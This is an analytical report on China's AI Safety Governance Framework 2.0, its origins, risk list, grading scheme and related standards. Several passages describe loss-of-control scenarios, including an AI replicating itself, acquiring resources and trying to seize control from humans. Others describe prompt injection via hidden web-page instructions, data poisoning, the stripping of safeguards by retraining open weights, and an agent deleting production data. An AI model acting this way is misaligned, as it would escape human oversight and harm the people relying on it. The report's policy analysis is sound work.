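# China Cybersecurity Week 2025 in Kunming and the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

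## What was released in Kunming, and by whom?

On 15 September 2025, TC260, the committee that drafts many of China's technical standards for AI security, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The release took place in Kunming, the capital of Yunnan province in southwest China, at the main forum of the country's annual Cybersecurity Week, as Jiang reported in *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (2025). The framework lists AI risks and pairs them with countermeasures, but it has no legal force. The first version came out in September 2024, and version 3.0 replaced the second on 14 September 2026.

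### Cybersecurity Week and its forum

China's National Cybersecurity Awareness Week, or Cybersecurity Week, is a public campaign held in a different city each year. Its hosts include the Communist Party's Publicity Department and the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, according to Xinhua's *China launches Cybersecurity Week with focus on people* (2024). Much of the programme has little to do with AI. The 2024 event in Guangzhou included campus awareness events, a recruitment fair, a venture capital session and a competition for entrepreneurs. In 2023, the organisers highlighted public concerns, including telephone and internet scams and young people's online safety, according to Xinhua's *Personal information protection a key issue for China's cybersecurity awareness week* (2023).

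China Cybersecurity Week 2025 ran from 15 to 21 September under the theme "Cybersecurity for the People, Cybersecurity relies on the People", according to PCPD's *Building National Cybersecurity* (2025). The PCPD, Hong Kong's privacy regulator, sent a speaker to Kunming. Xinhua's *China to unveil new version of AI safety governance framework* (2025) had announced the same dates a week before the event. Kunming hosted the opening ceremony, the main forum and an exhibition of security products, while other places held their own events. A Hong Kong sub-forum on 19 September drew more than 400 experts and business leaders, according to the Hong Kong government's *2025 China Cybersecurity Week Hong Kong Sub-forum explores Hong Kong's cybersecurity trends* (2025).

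The week's main technical event was a cybersecurity technology summit forum, held from 15 to 17 September, with 12 sub-forums, one of them devoted to AI. Gao Lin, an official of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission's office, described the plan at a press conference on 8 September, which Jiang covered in *AI risks, collaborative defense focus of Kunming cyber forum* (2025). Gao named sub-forums on joint cyber defence, AI security, cross-border data, critical infrastructure and cloud services. Xinhua also lists the security of government systems, personal data protection and data compliance.

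That sub-forum was probably what Red Hot Cyber's *Next Cybersecurity* (2025) calls the Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Forum, where researchers and industry staff discussed AI risks, governance measures and the security of algorithms and applications. Much of the Italian outlet's coverage of Kunming is about using AI for defence. Zou Hong, a technician presenting at the week's security fair, described a system in which models of different sizes screen attack alerts in three layers, and said it reduced false or irrelevant alerts by over 98%. Red Hot Cyber does not explain how Zou's team measured the reduction.

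TC260 also held its second standardisation week of 2025 in Kunming, from 14 to 18 September, with more than 900 Chinese participants and over 30 foreign experts from two international standards committees. The programme included a panel on AI security and a symposium that covered generative AI, according to *SAC/TC260 2nd Standardization Week 2025 Held in Kunming* from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work. During the week, seven working groups discussed which national cybersecurity standards China would need in 2026. Many of the people who would have to turn the framework into standards were therefore in Kunming when it was released.

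### The bodies behind the framework

News reports variously credit the framework to TC260, the national emergency response centre (CNCERT/CC) and "the Chinese government". According to the official announcement, translated into English in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guided the work, CNCERT/CC organised the drafting, and the result is a technical document of TC260.

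The CAC regulates the internet, data and AI. Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, call it the most powerful regulator in those fields in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). The CAC and the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission's office, where Gao Lin works, are one organisation with a state name and a Party name. According to the law firm summary in Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025), TC260 published the framework "in collaboration with" CNCERT/CC, which coordinates China's response to network attacks and failures. Sheehan and Singer place both bodies under the CAC.

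According to Geopolitechs, TC260 led the work on version 1.0 in 2024 and gathered comments from the AI community. CNCERT/CC, which handles cybersecurity incidents day to day, led the drafting of version 2.0. The CAC gave no reason for the change in its announcement.

Outside the state, the drafters drew on what the announcement calls professional AI institutions, research institutes and companies. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements list the most influential technical organisations close to government, as well as leading research laboratories, universities, and firms including Alibaba and Huawei. They think the breadth of this coalition suggests that the framework may serve as a foundation for later policy. It is some evidence for that, but the acknowledgements do not show who wrote what, and companies have their own reasons to take part when a regulator's committee drafts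 guidance for them.

### A technical document, and the word anquan

The framework is not one of the two kinds of Chinese national standard, recommended or mandatory. TC260 called version 1.0 "essential technical guidance", according to China Daily (2024), and version 2.0 has the same status, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. Sheehan and Singer compare it with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, which is also voluntary, but they expect the Chinese framework to be turned into firm requirements faster. Version 1.0 is a precedent for this, because TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out four months after its release, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025. According to Geopolitechs, the CAC did not hurry to issue more binding law after its rules on generative AI, and TC260's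 yearly updates let the regulator keep its influence over the field in the meantime.

The framework has no settled English name. The Chinese title contains the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety", roughly protection against accidents and harmful behaviour by the system, and "security", protection against attackers. Writing in the newspaper China Daily, Jiang called it the "AI Security Governance Framework" on 8 September 2025, before its release, and the "Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework" a week later, after it came out. Bird & Bird use "Security". TC260's own English text of version 1.0 has "safety" in the title and "safety and security risks" in one of the headings. Other Chinese institutions use both words. A set of industry commitments presented in Shanghai in July 2025, which the site Secrss reproduced in both languages, has a single *anquan* in its Chinese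 title and "Security and Safety" in the English one. The translation newsletter ChinAI uses "Safety/Security".

The ambiguity can mislead readers who expect "AI safety" to have the meaning common among Western researchers. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), the official English text of version 1.0, puts the theft of a model's parameters in the same classification as foreign export restrictions on chips, fake news spread to interfere in a country's internal affairs, and AI that copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. That meaning covers only a small part of the list, which is mostly about data, content, crime and infrastructure.

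### Version 1.0 and the reasons for an update

TC260 released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024, during that year's Cybersecurity Week. Its stated purpose was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 proposal for how countries should govern AI together. The framework opens with four principles: caution combined with openness to innovation, quick adjustment to new risks, the joint use of technical and managerial measures, and international cooperation. It then divides risks into inherent risks, which come from models and algorithms, data, and the surrounding computing system, and application risks, which arise in cyberspace, the physical world, people's beliefs, and ethics. The lettered entries under these headings total 26 risks. The rest of the framework covers technical countermeasures matched to the risks, broader governance measures, and separate safety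 guidelines for four groups: model developers, service providers, users in key areas such as government, and the general public.

TC260 had said in that first version that the control measures would need continuous updating as the technology changed. A year later, the drafters explained in the preface to version 2.0 what had changed, and Jiang summarised their reasons in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025). Progress had gone "beyond expectation" in two respects. High-performance reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, had sharply raised what AI could do. Small, efficient open-source models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, had made it much cheaper and easier to put an AI system into service. The drafters added that the forms and scale of the risks, and people's understanding of them, were also changing quickly.

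A more capable model makes each failure or misuse more serious. A cheap downloadable model lets many more people run AI systems, and many of them will never deal with a provider whom a regulator could supervise. At the press conference before the event, Gao Lin gave a slightly different list of developments that included light open-source models and the spread of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own (Jiang translates the term as "intelligent agents").

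The drafters kept the basic structure of the first version. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the main changes are a third category of risk for AI's wider effects on society and the environment, a five-level scheme for grading risks, and safety guidelines organized by the stages of a system's life rather than by group, as in version 1.0. TC260 issued the text in Chinese and English at the same time.

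### Other AI security announcements of the week

None of the other AI security announcements tied to the week is binding either. The most substantial is the White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance. China Telecom, a large state-owned telephone company, issued it with the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security (the police ministry), Huawei, the payments company Ant Group, the journal *Information Security Research*, Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other partners. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025) describes its contents.

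The white paper sorts risks by stage of an agent's work: perceiving its environment, planning and deciding, learning and remembering, and executing a task. This order is sensible because an attack can enter at one stage and do its damage at another. For example, a web page with hidden instructions reaches an agent through perception, may be stored in its memory, and causes harm only when the agent later sends a file or makes a payment. Building on this classification, the paper proposes a protection scheme for every technical layer and every phase of an agent's life, and sets out who is responsible for which risks. It ends with 33 specific measures for organisations that design, deploy or run agents, and with cases from China Telecom and its partners.

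The white paper has unusual backing for an industry paper because a police research institute is among its issuers, but its measures are still only recommendations. The university that described it has an interest in it, since Gu Dawu, a professor there, was one of the chief editors. The university calls the scheme innovative but reports no test of whether the 33 measures stop attacks. Gao had named agents as a reason for updating the framework, and the white paper shows that Chinese industry already had a detailed document devoted to them that same week.

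On 16 September, at an investment and cross-border business conference held in Kunming during the week, the security company 360 and China Telecom's Yunnan branch launched a commercial platform to protect cross-border data flows. Huanqiu's *360胡振泉* (2025) reported the launch from a speech by 360's president, Hu Zhenquan. Hu argued that a Chinese firm offering AI services abroad has to satisfy several sets of rules at once, and that content is the most sensitive point. What the model generates for foreign users must be accurate and must also meet China's requirements on data that crosses the border. 360 proposes using models to oversee other models, and its product combines four agents that cover content, the security of other agents, software and risk assessment. This description comes from the company selling the product, and it creates no obligation for anyone else.

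A week before the event, Jiang reported that Gao had also promised that the summit forum would publish the results of tests on AI for cybersecurity, in which over 200 teams had taken part, and that the organisers would select the best teams in product development. In Beijing, more than 2,000 teams entered an AI-themed contest that the cyberspace and education authorities of Beijing, Tianjin, Hebei and Inner Mongolia ran as part of the week. The tasks included adversarial samples (inputs built to fool a model), detecting deepfakes and protecting the data behind large models. These tasks give an idea of which skills the authorities wanted to encourage. Three teams, two of them from universities, took first prize on 19 September, according to Cao (2025) in *Over 2,000 teams compete in AI-themed cybersecurity contest*.

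### The emergency response guidelines of 22 September

On 22 September, the day after Cybersecurity Week closed, TC260 published practice guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. These guidelines are not part of the framework. The fullest English account is in AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

The guidelines are for companies that provide AI services, and they cover three types of incident. Content incidents involve illegal or harmful output, including explanations of hacking or data theft techniques. Data incidents are leaks, tampering and poisoning, which means planting bad examples in training data. Cyberattacks include tampering with the model itself and flooding a service until it stops working. The provider assigns each incident to one of four levels based on the importance of the services and data affected, the business loss and the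 harm to society. Level 1, "especially major", would include AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. A mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of level 2, "major". Levels 3 and 4 are "significant" and "general".

Under the TC260 practice guideline, a provider prepares for incidents by setting up a response team, deciding who must be told at which point, training staff and running drills. It monitors the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, as well as the system's traffic, with automatic alerts. When an incident occurs, the provider classifies it, activates the matching plan, contains the damage (by suspending the service or retraining the model, for instance) and reports to the regulator. Afterwards, it audits the incident and revises its plans and training. The newsletter AI Safety in China notes that these steps closely follow China's existing standards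 for ordinary cybersecurity incidents. The guideline is advisory, so any enforceable duty to report must come from other rules, although the newsletter describes companies as required to notify regulators of significant incidents.

The guidelines barely cover frontier risks, the severe dangers that the most capable models might pose. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, they briefly mention AI-driven cyberattacks but omit all other dangerous misuse, as well as loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a system. A week earlier, the same committee had published a framework that covers both loss of control and AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction. The newsletter expects that the guidelines' reporting channels and response teams could later be used for such cases. They might, but some of the steps would need to change, because suspending a service can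 contain a leak but can't stop people from running a model whose weights they have already downloaded.

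## Which risks did version 2.0 add or rewrite?

The risk list grew only slightly, from 26 entries in version 1.0 to nearly thirty in version 2.0, by Sheehan and Singer's count. The drafters added subjects such as data centres' electricity use and people's attachment to chatbots. But some risks that commentators presented as new in 2025, most clearly weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, were already in the 2024 text, more briefly or under another heading.

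### The three categories

Inherent risks come from the technology itself. A model may give answers that nobody can explain, repeat the biases in its training data, or fail when an attacker slightly alters the input. The training data may contain planted errors or leak personal details.

Application risks arise when people use an AI system. For example, fraudsters can use deepfakes, a faulty system can interrupt critical infrastructure, and a chatbot can help someone learn how to make a chemical weapon.

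Derivative risks are the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. SESEC's examples are job replacement, pressure on resources and energy, amplified bias, and threats to education and innovation. These harms can build up even when every system works as intended. If an insurer replaces its clerks with reliable software, the clerks lose their jobs even though nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has attacked the system. Responsibility is also harder to assign. A developer can correct a biased model and a provider can block a fraudster's account, but no single company can be held responsible for employment across an economy.

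English accounts describe the third category differently. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) calls it "societal". *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, counts disinformation, crime and weaponisation among the "broader societal risks". Lin's grouping is thematic and a poor guide to the framework's own headings, since Jiang describes weapons as one of the "real-world threats", separate from the derivative risks.

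### Was the derivative category new?

Version 2.0 added the derivative risk category in 2025, as SESEC and Jiang both report. Geopolitechs describes version 1.0 as already having all three categories, but TC260 used only the inherent and application headings in that version, and AI Safety in China described the same two categories in 2024.

Many of the risks in the derivative category were already in version 1.0. That version's last group of application risks, "ethical risks", had three entries: worsening discrimination and a widening "intelligence divide" between regions, challenges to the traditional social order, and AI that becomes uncontrollable. All three appear again in descriptions of the derivative category, so Geopolitechs is right that version 1.0 dealt with risks of this type. But two of the newsletter's other examples, data centres' electricity use and students' loss of creativity,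 are not in the 2024 risk list. The most likely explanation is that Geopolitechs attributed the newer classification to the older document.

Version 2.0 also seems to have moved weaknesses in the computing system around a model from inherent risks to application risks. In version 1.0, TC260 put software defects, backdoors and disruptions to the chip supply under inherent risks. Geopolitechs lists flaws in chips and software among the application risks in version 2.0, and Lin's summary also puts vulnerabilities there.

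### Old and new wording

The table compares the two versions on the subjects that changed most. The 2024 wording comes from TC260's English text, and the 2025 wording comes from passages quoted or summarised by Jiang and by Sheehan and Singer.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reused and open-source models | Flaws in foundation models cause "risk transmission to downstream models" | Open-source models pass on and amplify defects, and make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'" |
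| Weapons | AI reduces "the capability requirements for non-experts" | "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", through training data and retrieval tools |
| Loss of control | AI might replicate itself and try "to seize control from humans" | The same behaviour, after sudden "leaps" in intelligence |
| Work | AI changes "traditional views on employment" | "A significant decline in demand for traditional labor" |
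| Electricity, land and water | No entry | Disorderly building of computing infrastructure speeds up their consumption |
| Emotional dependence | No entry | Human-like products lead users to "form emotional dependence" |
| Learning and research | Changing views on education | Reliance on AI weakens "independent learning, research, and creative capacity" |

Small differences in the English wording are weak evidence that the drafters changed their minds, because quotations of the same passage can vary. Jiang has a "marked" decline in demand for labour, for example, where Sheehan and Singer have a "significant" one. A new cause, culprit or kind of harm is better evidence.

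### Open-source models

The closest entry in version 1.0 concerns the reuse of models. TC260 noted that developers commonly build applications by fine-tuning a foundation model, which means training a large general model a little further for a particular task. These applications may inherit security flaws from the foundation model. The words "open source" do not appear in the 2024 risk list.

Version 2.0 extends this reasoning to open-source models and adds that defects can grow worse as they spread. According to Sheehan and Singer, a weakness in an open-source base model could cascade to other systems as users adapt and deploy the model. The problem is more serious than with a model hosted by its developer, who can fix it once for all customers. When thousands of people hold their own copies, each has to learn of the flaw and replace their copy, and some will already have built other models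 on top of it.

Version 2.0 added a warning about "malicious models", which criminals train for their own purposes. Version 1.0 had separate entries on crime and on cyberattacks, with examples such as phishing emails, malicious code and lessons in criminal techniques. In all of these, the criminal uses AI as a tool, and a provider may be able to notice and refuse. Someone who has the weights of a capable model can instead use a private machine to train it further on examples of fraud or malware until it stops refusing such requests.

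Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative discussion of open-weight risks from the Chinese government, which has generally supported open-source models. A comparison with version 1.0 supports their claim, but only for the framework itself. Half of the discussion rewrites earlier material, since the committee already understood how flaws spread from one model to another, and the other half is new.

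### Knowledge about weapons

In 2024 TC260 covered weapons in an entry on the misuse of dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. It warned that AI could make it far easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same entry covered cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically. The entry lists missiles but not radiological weapons, so it differs from the CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) category that analysts often use.

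Version 2.0 explains how a model could offer such help. According to the passages in Jiang, developers often train models on broad datasets that may include basic knowledge about these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents when a user asks a question and passes the results to the model. Extremists or terrorists could exploit either route. The drafters also described the harm in more international terms. In 2024 they listed national security, economic security and public health, while in 2025 they wrote about the weakening of existing control regimes and greater danger to peace in all regions.

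The reference to retrieval is probably the most useful part of the new text. Version 1.0 had already told developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training sets, but this filtering is of limited use if the finished system can look up the excluded documents later.

Sheehan and Singer describe the passage as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models are trained on dual-use knowledge. That is fair, but it was not the first. AI Safety in China highlighted biological weapons and cyberattacks in its 2024 summary of version 1.0. Zhang and colleagues point to the committee's February 2024 draft of its security requirements for generative AI services, written seven months before version 1.0. In that draft, the committee told model providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, and named biological and chemical weapons, malware and self-replicating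 AI.

In this part of version 2.0, "loss of control" refers to governments losing control over who has knowledge of weapons. The phrase can mislead because the AI system may be doing exactly what its user asks.

### Loss of control over AI

The last entry in TC260's 2024 risk list was loss of control in the usual sense. It warned that a future AI might acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to take control from humans. The version 2.0 passage that Jiang quotes lists the same five elements in the same order, so the warning about self-awareness is not new, though Jiang reports with some surprise that version 2.0 "even" includes it.

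Version 2.0 adds a way for this to happen. It says that sudden, unexpected "leaps" in AI intelligence cannot be ruled out, and that the other behaviour follows from them. If abilities rise gradually, regular testing should show a model getting better at, say, copying itself to another computer, which gives its developer time to react. After a leap, the last reassuring test result may be a poor guide to the current system. Neither version's passage gives a probability or a date.

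Version 1.0 already covered AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whom Sheehan and Singer quote, wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks "into policy considerations" and gave these two as examples. He is wrong if he meant that version 2.0 added them, but the claim is defensible as a description of emphasis, because the drafters also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles.

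The entry describes an extreme case, but Chinese authorities soon faced a more ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues describe how OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. CNCERT/CC warned that the agent might misunderstand its instructions and delete emails or core production data. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned about malicious takeover and unauthorised actions. An agent with broad permissions and a mistaken idea of what its user wants can cause such problems without a leap in intelligence or a desire for power.

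### Work, resources and dependence

Version 1.0 contained only one vague sentence about work. TC260 expected AI to change the tools and relations of production, speed up the restructuring of traditional industries, and alter traditional views on employment, fertility and education, all of which would challenge the social order. The sentence covered attitudes to employment but not whether there would be enough jobs.

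Version 2.0 addresses that question directly, in the vocabulary of Marxist economics. The drafters argue that as capital, technology and data become more important in the economy, the value of labour and the demand for traditional labour both fall. Sheehan and Singer call this passage a marked upgrade on the old sentence. Jiang's quotations show that version 2.0 also keeps the old sentence almost unchanged, including the parts about childbirth and education. The drafters therefore added a specific economic claim to their general worry about social order. The quoted passage does not estimate how many jobs are at risk or how soon.

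The warning about resources has no real predecessor in version 1.0, whose entry on computing infrastructure dealt with attackers who waste computing power and threats that spread from one part of a network to another. According to Jiang's summary, version 2.0 warns that disorderly building of computing infrastructure is using up electricity, land and water faster and making green, low-carbon development harder. "Disorderly" implies that poor planning is partly to blame, which a government can correct without asking anyone to use less AI.

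Version 2.0 also added emotional dependence. The "cognitive risks" in version 1.0 came from information, through propaganda and personalised feeds that show people more of what they already believe. The new risk comes from the relationship between user and product. People can become emotionally dependent on an AI system that behaves like a person, and the dependence then shapes what they do. This can happen even if everything the system tells them is true.

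The drafters added a related concern that people who rely on AI tools may lose the ability to study, investigate and create on their own. In version 1.0, education had appeared only as one of the subjects on which traditional views might change. Sheehan and Singer also found a warning in version 2.0 about scientific ethics in fields such as biology and genetics, where AI makes biological information more widely accessible.

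### The constant concern with content

Most of the technical risks in Lin's summary of version 2.0, including bias, weak robustness, adversarial attacks, data poisoning and privacy leaks, already had entries in version 1.0, as did disinformation and crime. The most persistent theme is information content, meaning what AI systems produce and what people see as a result. By a rough count, six of the 26 entries in version 1.0 were about it: false output, harmful material in training data, illegal or damaging content, unlabelled AI output, personalised feeds and "cognitive warfare". TC260 placed content safety first among the application risks and connected it to "ideological security", the protection of the Party's political ideas.

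Sheehan and Singer find the same "unwavering focus" in version 2.0. They caution that a list of nearly thirty risks does not show which ones the Party cares about most. The Party's binding AI rules have mainly dealt with politically sensitive content, and Sheehan and Singer expect that to continue.

The rules for releasing a model support this view. Under the CAC's 2023 measures, providers of public generative AI services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and show, among other things, that their models uphold "core socialist values". A recommended national standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks to check, in areas such as content, discrimination and individual rights. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add tests for catastrophic risks to the security assessment.

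## What does version 2.0 tell developers and regulators to do?

Version 2.0 gives regulators a method for grading AI systems by risk. It also lists more than thirty safety measures for the companies that build and run those systems, arranged by the stages of a system's life. All of this is advice, but TC260 soon began writing some of it into standards.

### Risk grading

In version 1.0, TC260 sorted risks by type but not by severity. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which sets different legal requirements for four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Version 2.0 has five levels, but they are not legally binding.

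An assessor grades a system on three factors. The first is its use, meaning its setting and task. A model that suggests films can do less harm than the same model suggesting drug doses. The second is its level of intelligence, because a system that plans and acts on its own can cause more damage before anyone notices than one that only answers questions. The third is scale, because an error in a popular product reaches more people. The assessor then assigns one of five risk levels, which SESEC lists as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. In Chinese, the top four labels are the usual official terms for grading accidents and emergencies, so civil servants already know them.

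The drafters want each sector's regulators to adopt and adapt this scheme, according to Sheehan and Singer. An energy regulator would decide what counts as a major risk on a power grid, for example, and an education regulator would do the same for schools.

Sheehan and Singer find the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Its main weakness is the last step, combining the three factors into one level, for which neither they nor SESEC report a rule. TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to using AI securely, has no formula either and calls for a "comprehensive" judgement.

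An invented example shows why the rule matters. Suppose ten million pupils use a homework chatbot, and a company uses an AI agent to operate one city's power grid. An assessor scores each factor from 1 to 5, to match the five levels. The scores and formulas do not come from the framework.

| | Use | Intelligence | Scale | Average | Highest score | Average, counting use twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
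| Homework chatbot | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.0 | 5 | 2.75 |
| Power grid agent | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.3 | 5 | 3.75 |

With a simple average, both systems score about 3, a considerable risk. If the assessor uses the highest score instead, both are extremely serious. Few people would accept either result, because a wrong answer about fractions does much less harm than a citywide blackout. If the assessor counts the score for use twice, the chatbot stays at 3 after rounding and the grid agent rises to 4, a major risk.

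The result also depends on what "scale" means, so two regulators could both follow the framework faithfully and grade the same system differently. The grid agent scores 1 here because only one copy of it is running. If scale means the number of people affected, it should score 5, which raises its simple average to 4.7.

### Human control

Version 2.0 adds a governance principle to the four from 2024. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual study from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, gives its heading in English as "Ensure trustworthy application and prevent loss of control". The principle calls for technical safeguards, value alignment (building systems whose goals agree with human values) and cooperation in governance, so that AI always stays under human control.

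Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website, as Jiang reported. In Wang's view, the aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The change is smaller than that suggests, because version 1.0 already had provisions on human control and value alignment. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes a commentary on that version in which a researcher at a government security testing centre highlighted them.

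Version 2.0 also adds an appendix on the fundamental principles of trustworthy AI, which lists human control first. Developers should build a system of human control into the critical stages of an AI system, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". Jiang writes that the appendix "mandates" this, but that word is too strong for a voluntary document.

Final authority could mean that a person approves each important action, or that people set limits in advance and can overrule the system later. An agent on a power grid may have to react to a fault in less than a second, which is too fast for an operator to approve the action first. A bank could have staff approve each lending decision that a system recommends, but this would be expensive.

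Version 2.0 recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker is usually a mechanism that stops a system automatically when it crosses a set limit. One-click control lets a person stop the system or take over with a single command. Both can work if the operator still controls the computers involved. They would do little against the extreme case in the framework's risk list, an AI that replicates itself and acquires outside resources, because copies may be running on machines the operator cannot reach.

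Stopping a system can also be dangerous. If the grid agent shuts down during a storm, someone else has to run the grid. In the 2026 draft guide, TC260 therefore advised operators to prepare for serious incidents with an emergency shutdown or a backup product, and with a way to return to an earlier version. A system that interacts with people in physical space should also have a shutdown control that is easy to work by hand.

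Version 2.0 also says that developers should regularly test whether a model might get out of control. The English text in the Tsinghua glossary says they "will be required to", but the Chinese text beside it has no word for "required". Such tests need a definition of failure. Li Qiang, the legal scholar who wrote the glossary entry, found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing and used the framework to construct one. Under his definition, a system is out of control if it does not work towards the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Taken literally, the part about goals covers any chatbot that misunderstands a question, so a tester would still have to decide which failures are serious.

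### Weapons data, content labels and safety tests

Version 2.0 repeats the advice from version 1.0 to keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training, so that AI systems don't help people make weapons. Developers have to decide which data to exclude, because much of the chemistry behind weapons is also useful in medicine and industry.

Framework 2.0 also calls for guardrails, which are filters that check what users type and what the model answers, using written rules and a second model that recognises harmful material. A guardrail can block a dangerous answer whether the model learned the information in training or retrieved it. The framework also calls for controls on the end use of AI, with specific requirements for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile settings. These controls would mostly affect laboratories and companies that a government can inspect,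 and would have much less effect on the terrorists the framework warns about.

Version 2.0 relies mainly on labelling and tracing to counter deceptive content. A label shows readers that a picture or text came from AI, and a hidden mark in the file can help investigators find the service that produced it. Hong Yanqing, the Beijing professor who wrote about the framework's existential risks, argued that this approach is consistent with American and European practice, according to Jiang. Labels work best on content from honest providers, since a forger can remove them or use a model that adds none. Version 2.0 also recommends deepfake detection tools and source checks where a forgery would be especially harmful, such as in government information and court evidence.

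The governance section of version 2.0 also calls for "establishing an AI safety assessment system". Sheehan and Singer consider this particularly important because China hopes that standards and tests will make heavy regulation unnecessary. They point out that the science of measuring AI safety was immature everywhere, and that China's tests for frontier risks lagged behind those of the United States in October 2025. If the tests miss a danger, a regulator who relied on them has no stricter rule to fall back on.

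Geopolitechs lists further governance measures, including ethical reviews, shared databases of risks and channels for public complaints.

### The answer on open-source models

Version 2.0 gives much less attention to countermeasures for open-source models than to their risks. Its technical advice is to better assess how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer call this "unsatisfying".

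Their criticism is fair. Better assessment can help a company that unknowingly builds on a flawed model, but it does nothing about criminals who retrain a model for fraud or malware, a danger the drafters had named. Most of the other countermeasures have the same limitation. Guardrails, content labels and emergency stops depend on the operator choosing to use them, and someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine can leave them out.

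A stronger response would have to begin before the developer publishes a model's weights. For example, the developer could measure how much retraining it takes to remove the model's safeguards, and withhold the model if it takes too little. Withholding models would conflict with China's general support for open-source AI.

Besides the technical advice, the framework's governance measures include open-source security, according to Geopolitechs. TC260's 2026 draft guide adds that organisations building on open-source resources should respect the licences, audit the frameworks and code they use, and fix vulnerabilities. This is sensible advice for honest users, but criminals will ignore it.

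### Advice for each stage of a system's life

Under version 1.0, with its separate guidelines for each group, a company that adapts a model, builds a product with it and then runs the service would have had to combine several lists. Geopolitechs gives examples of the new advice for each of the four stages in version 2.0:

- **Research and development:** create a way to return to an earlier version, so that the team can undo a faulty update.
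- **Deployment:** check third-party tools for vulnerabilities, because a secure model can still leak data through an insecure tool.
- **Operation:** keep logs and watermark the output, which helps investigators reconstruct an incident.
- **Use:** advise people not to enter sensitive data or rely on the system too much.

Version 1.0 already matched technical countermeasures to risks, so Geopolitechs understates what it did by describing the change to version 2.0 as one from a "declaration" to an "instruction manual". SESEC's more modest explanation is that advice for the whole life cycle leaves fewer gaps and fits how companies actually develop products.

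However, a list of stages does not show who is responsible for each measure. In the 2026 draft guide, TC260 reintroduced the actors, distinguishing those who supply data, those who build and deploy the system, those who run it, and those who use it. It also told organisations to name one person with primary responsibility for security and to record important decisions, such as the choice of model, so that investigators can trace responsibility after a serious incident. The guide has seven stages, from planning to retirement. When an organisation retires a system, it should dispose of the model's weights and related files so that nobody can restore them.

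### From guidance to standards

The framework is linked more closely to some later standards than to others. The draft AI Safety Standards System of January 2025, which both Concordia AI and Sheehan and Singer link to version 1.0, mapped 24 existing and planned standards. The planned standards covered topics including loss of control, alignment, agents and guardrails. Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on the proposed guide to guardrails, so inclusion in the draft did not mean that a standard was being developed.

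Sheehan and Singer also link the standards on labelling AI-generated content to version 1.0, because TC260 had put them on that map. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since the map included standards that already existed or were in progress. Version 2.0 supports labelling, but the legal duty to label is based on the government's measures on AI-generated content, not on the framework. TC260's 2026 guide tells services that can influence public opinion to comply with both those measures and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025.

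The grading standard is much more clearly connected to version 2.0. Ten days after the framework's release in Kunming, TC260 invited organisations to help draft the standard, and SESEC describes it as one of the standards that support the new framework. TC260 published a draft for public comment on 15 July 2026. According to Mok's *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), the draft sets out the steps for classifying an AI application.

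The deadline for comments is uncertain. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* gives 13 September 2027 and suggests the unusually long period means TC260 expects many comments from industry. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* gives the same date and lists the standard as "in consultation". But 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after the draft's publication, so the year may be a mistake, in which case the consultation has already closed.

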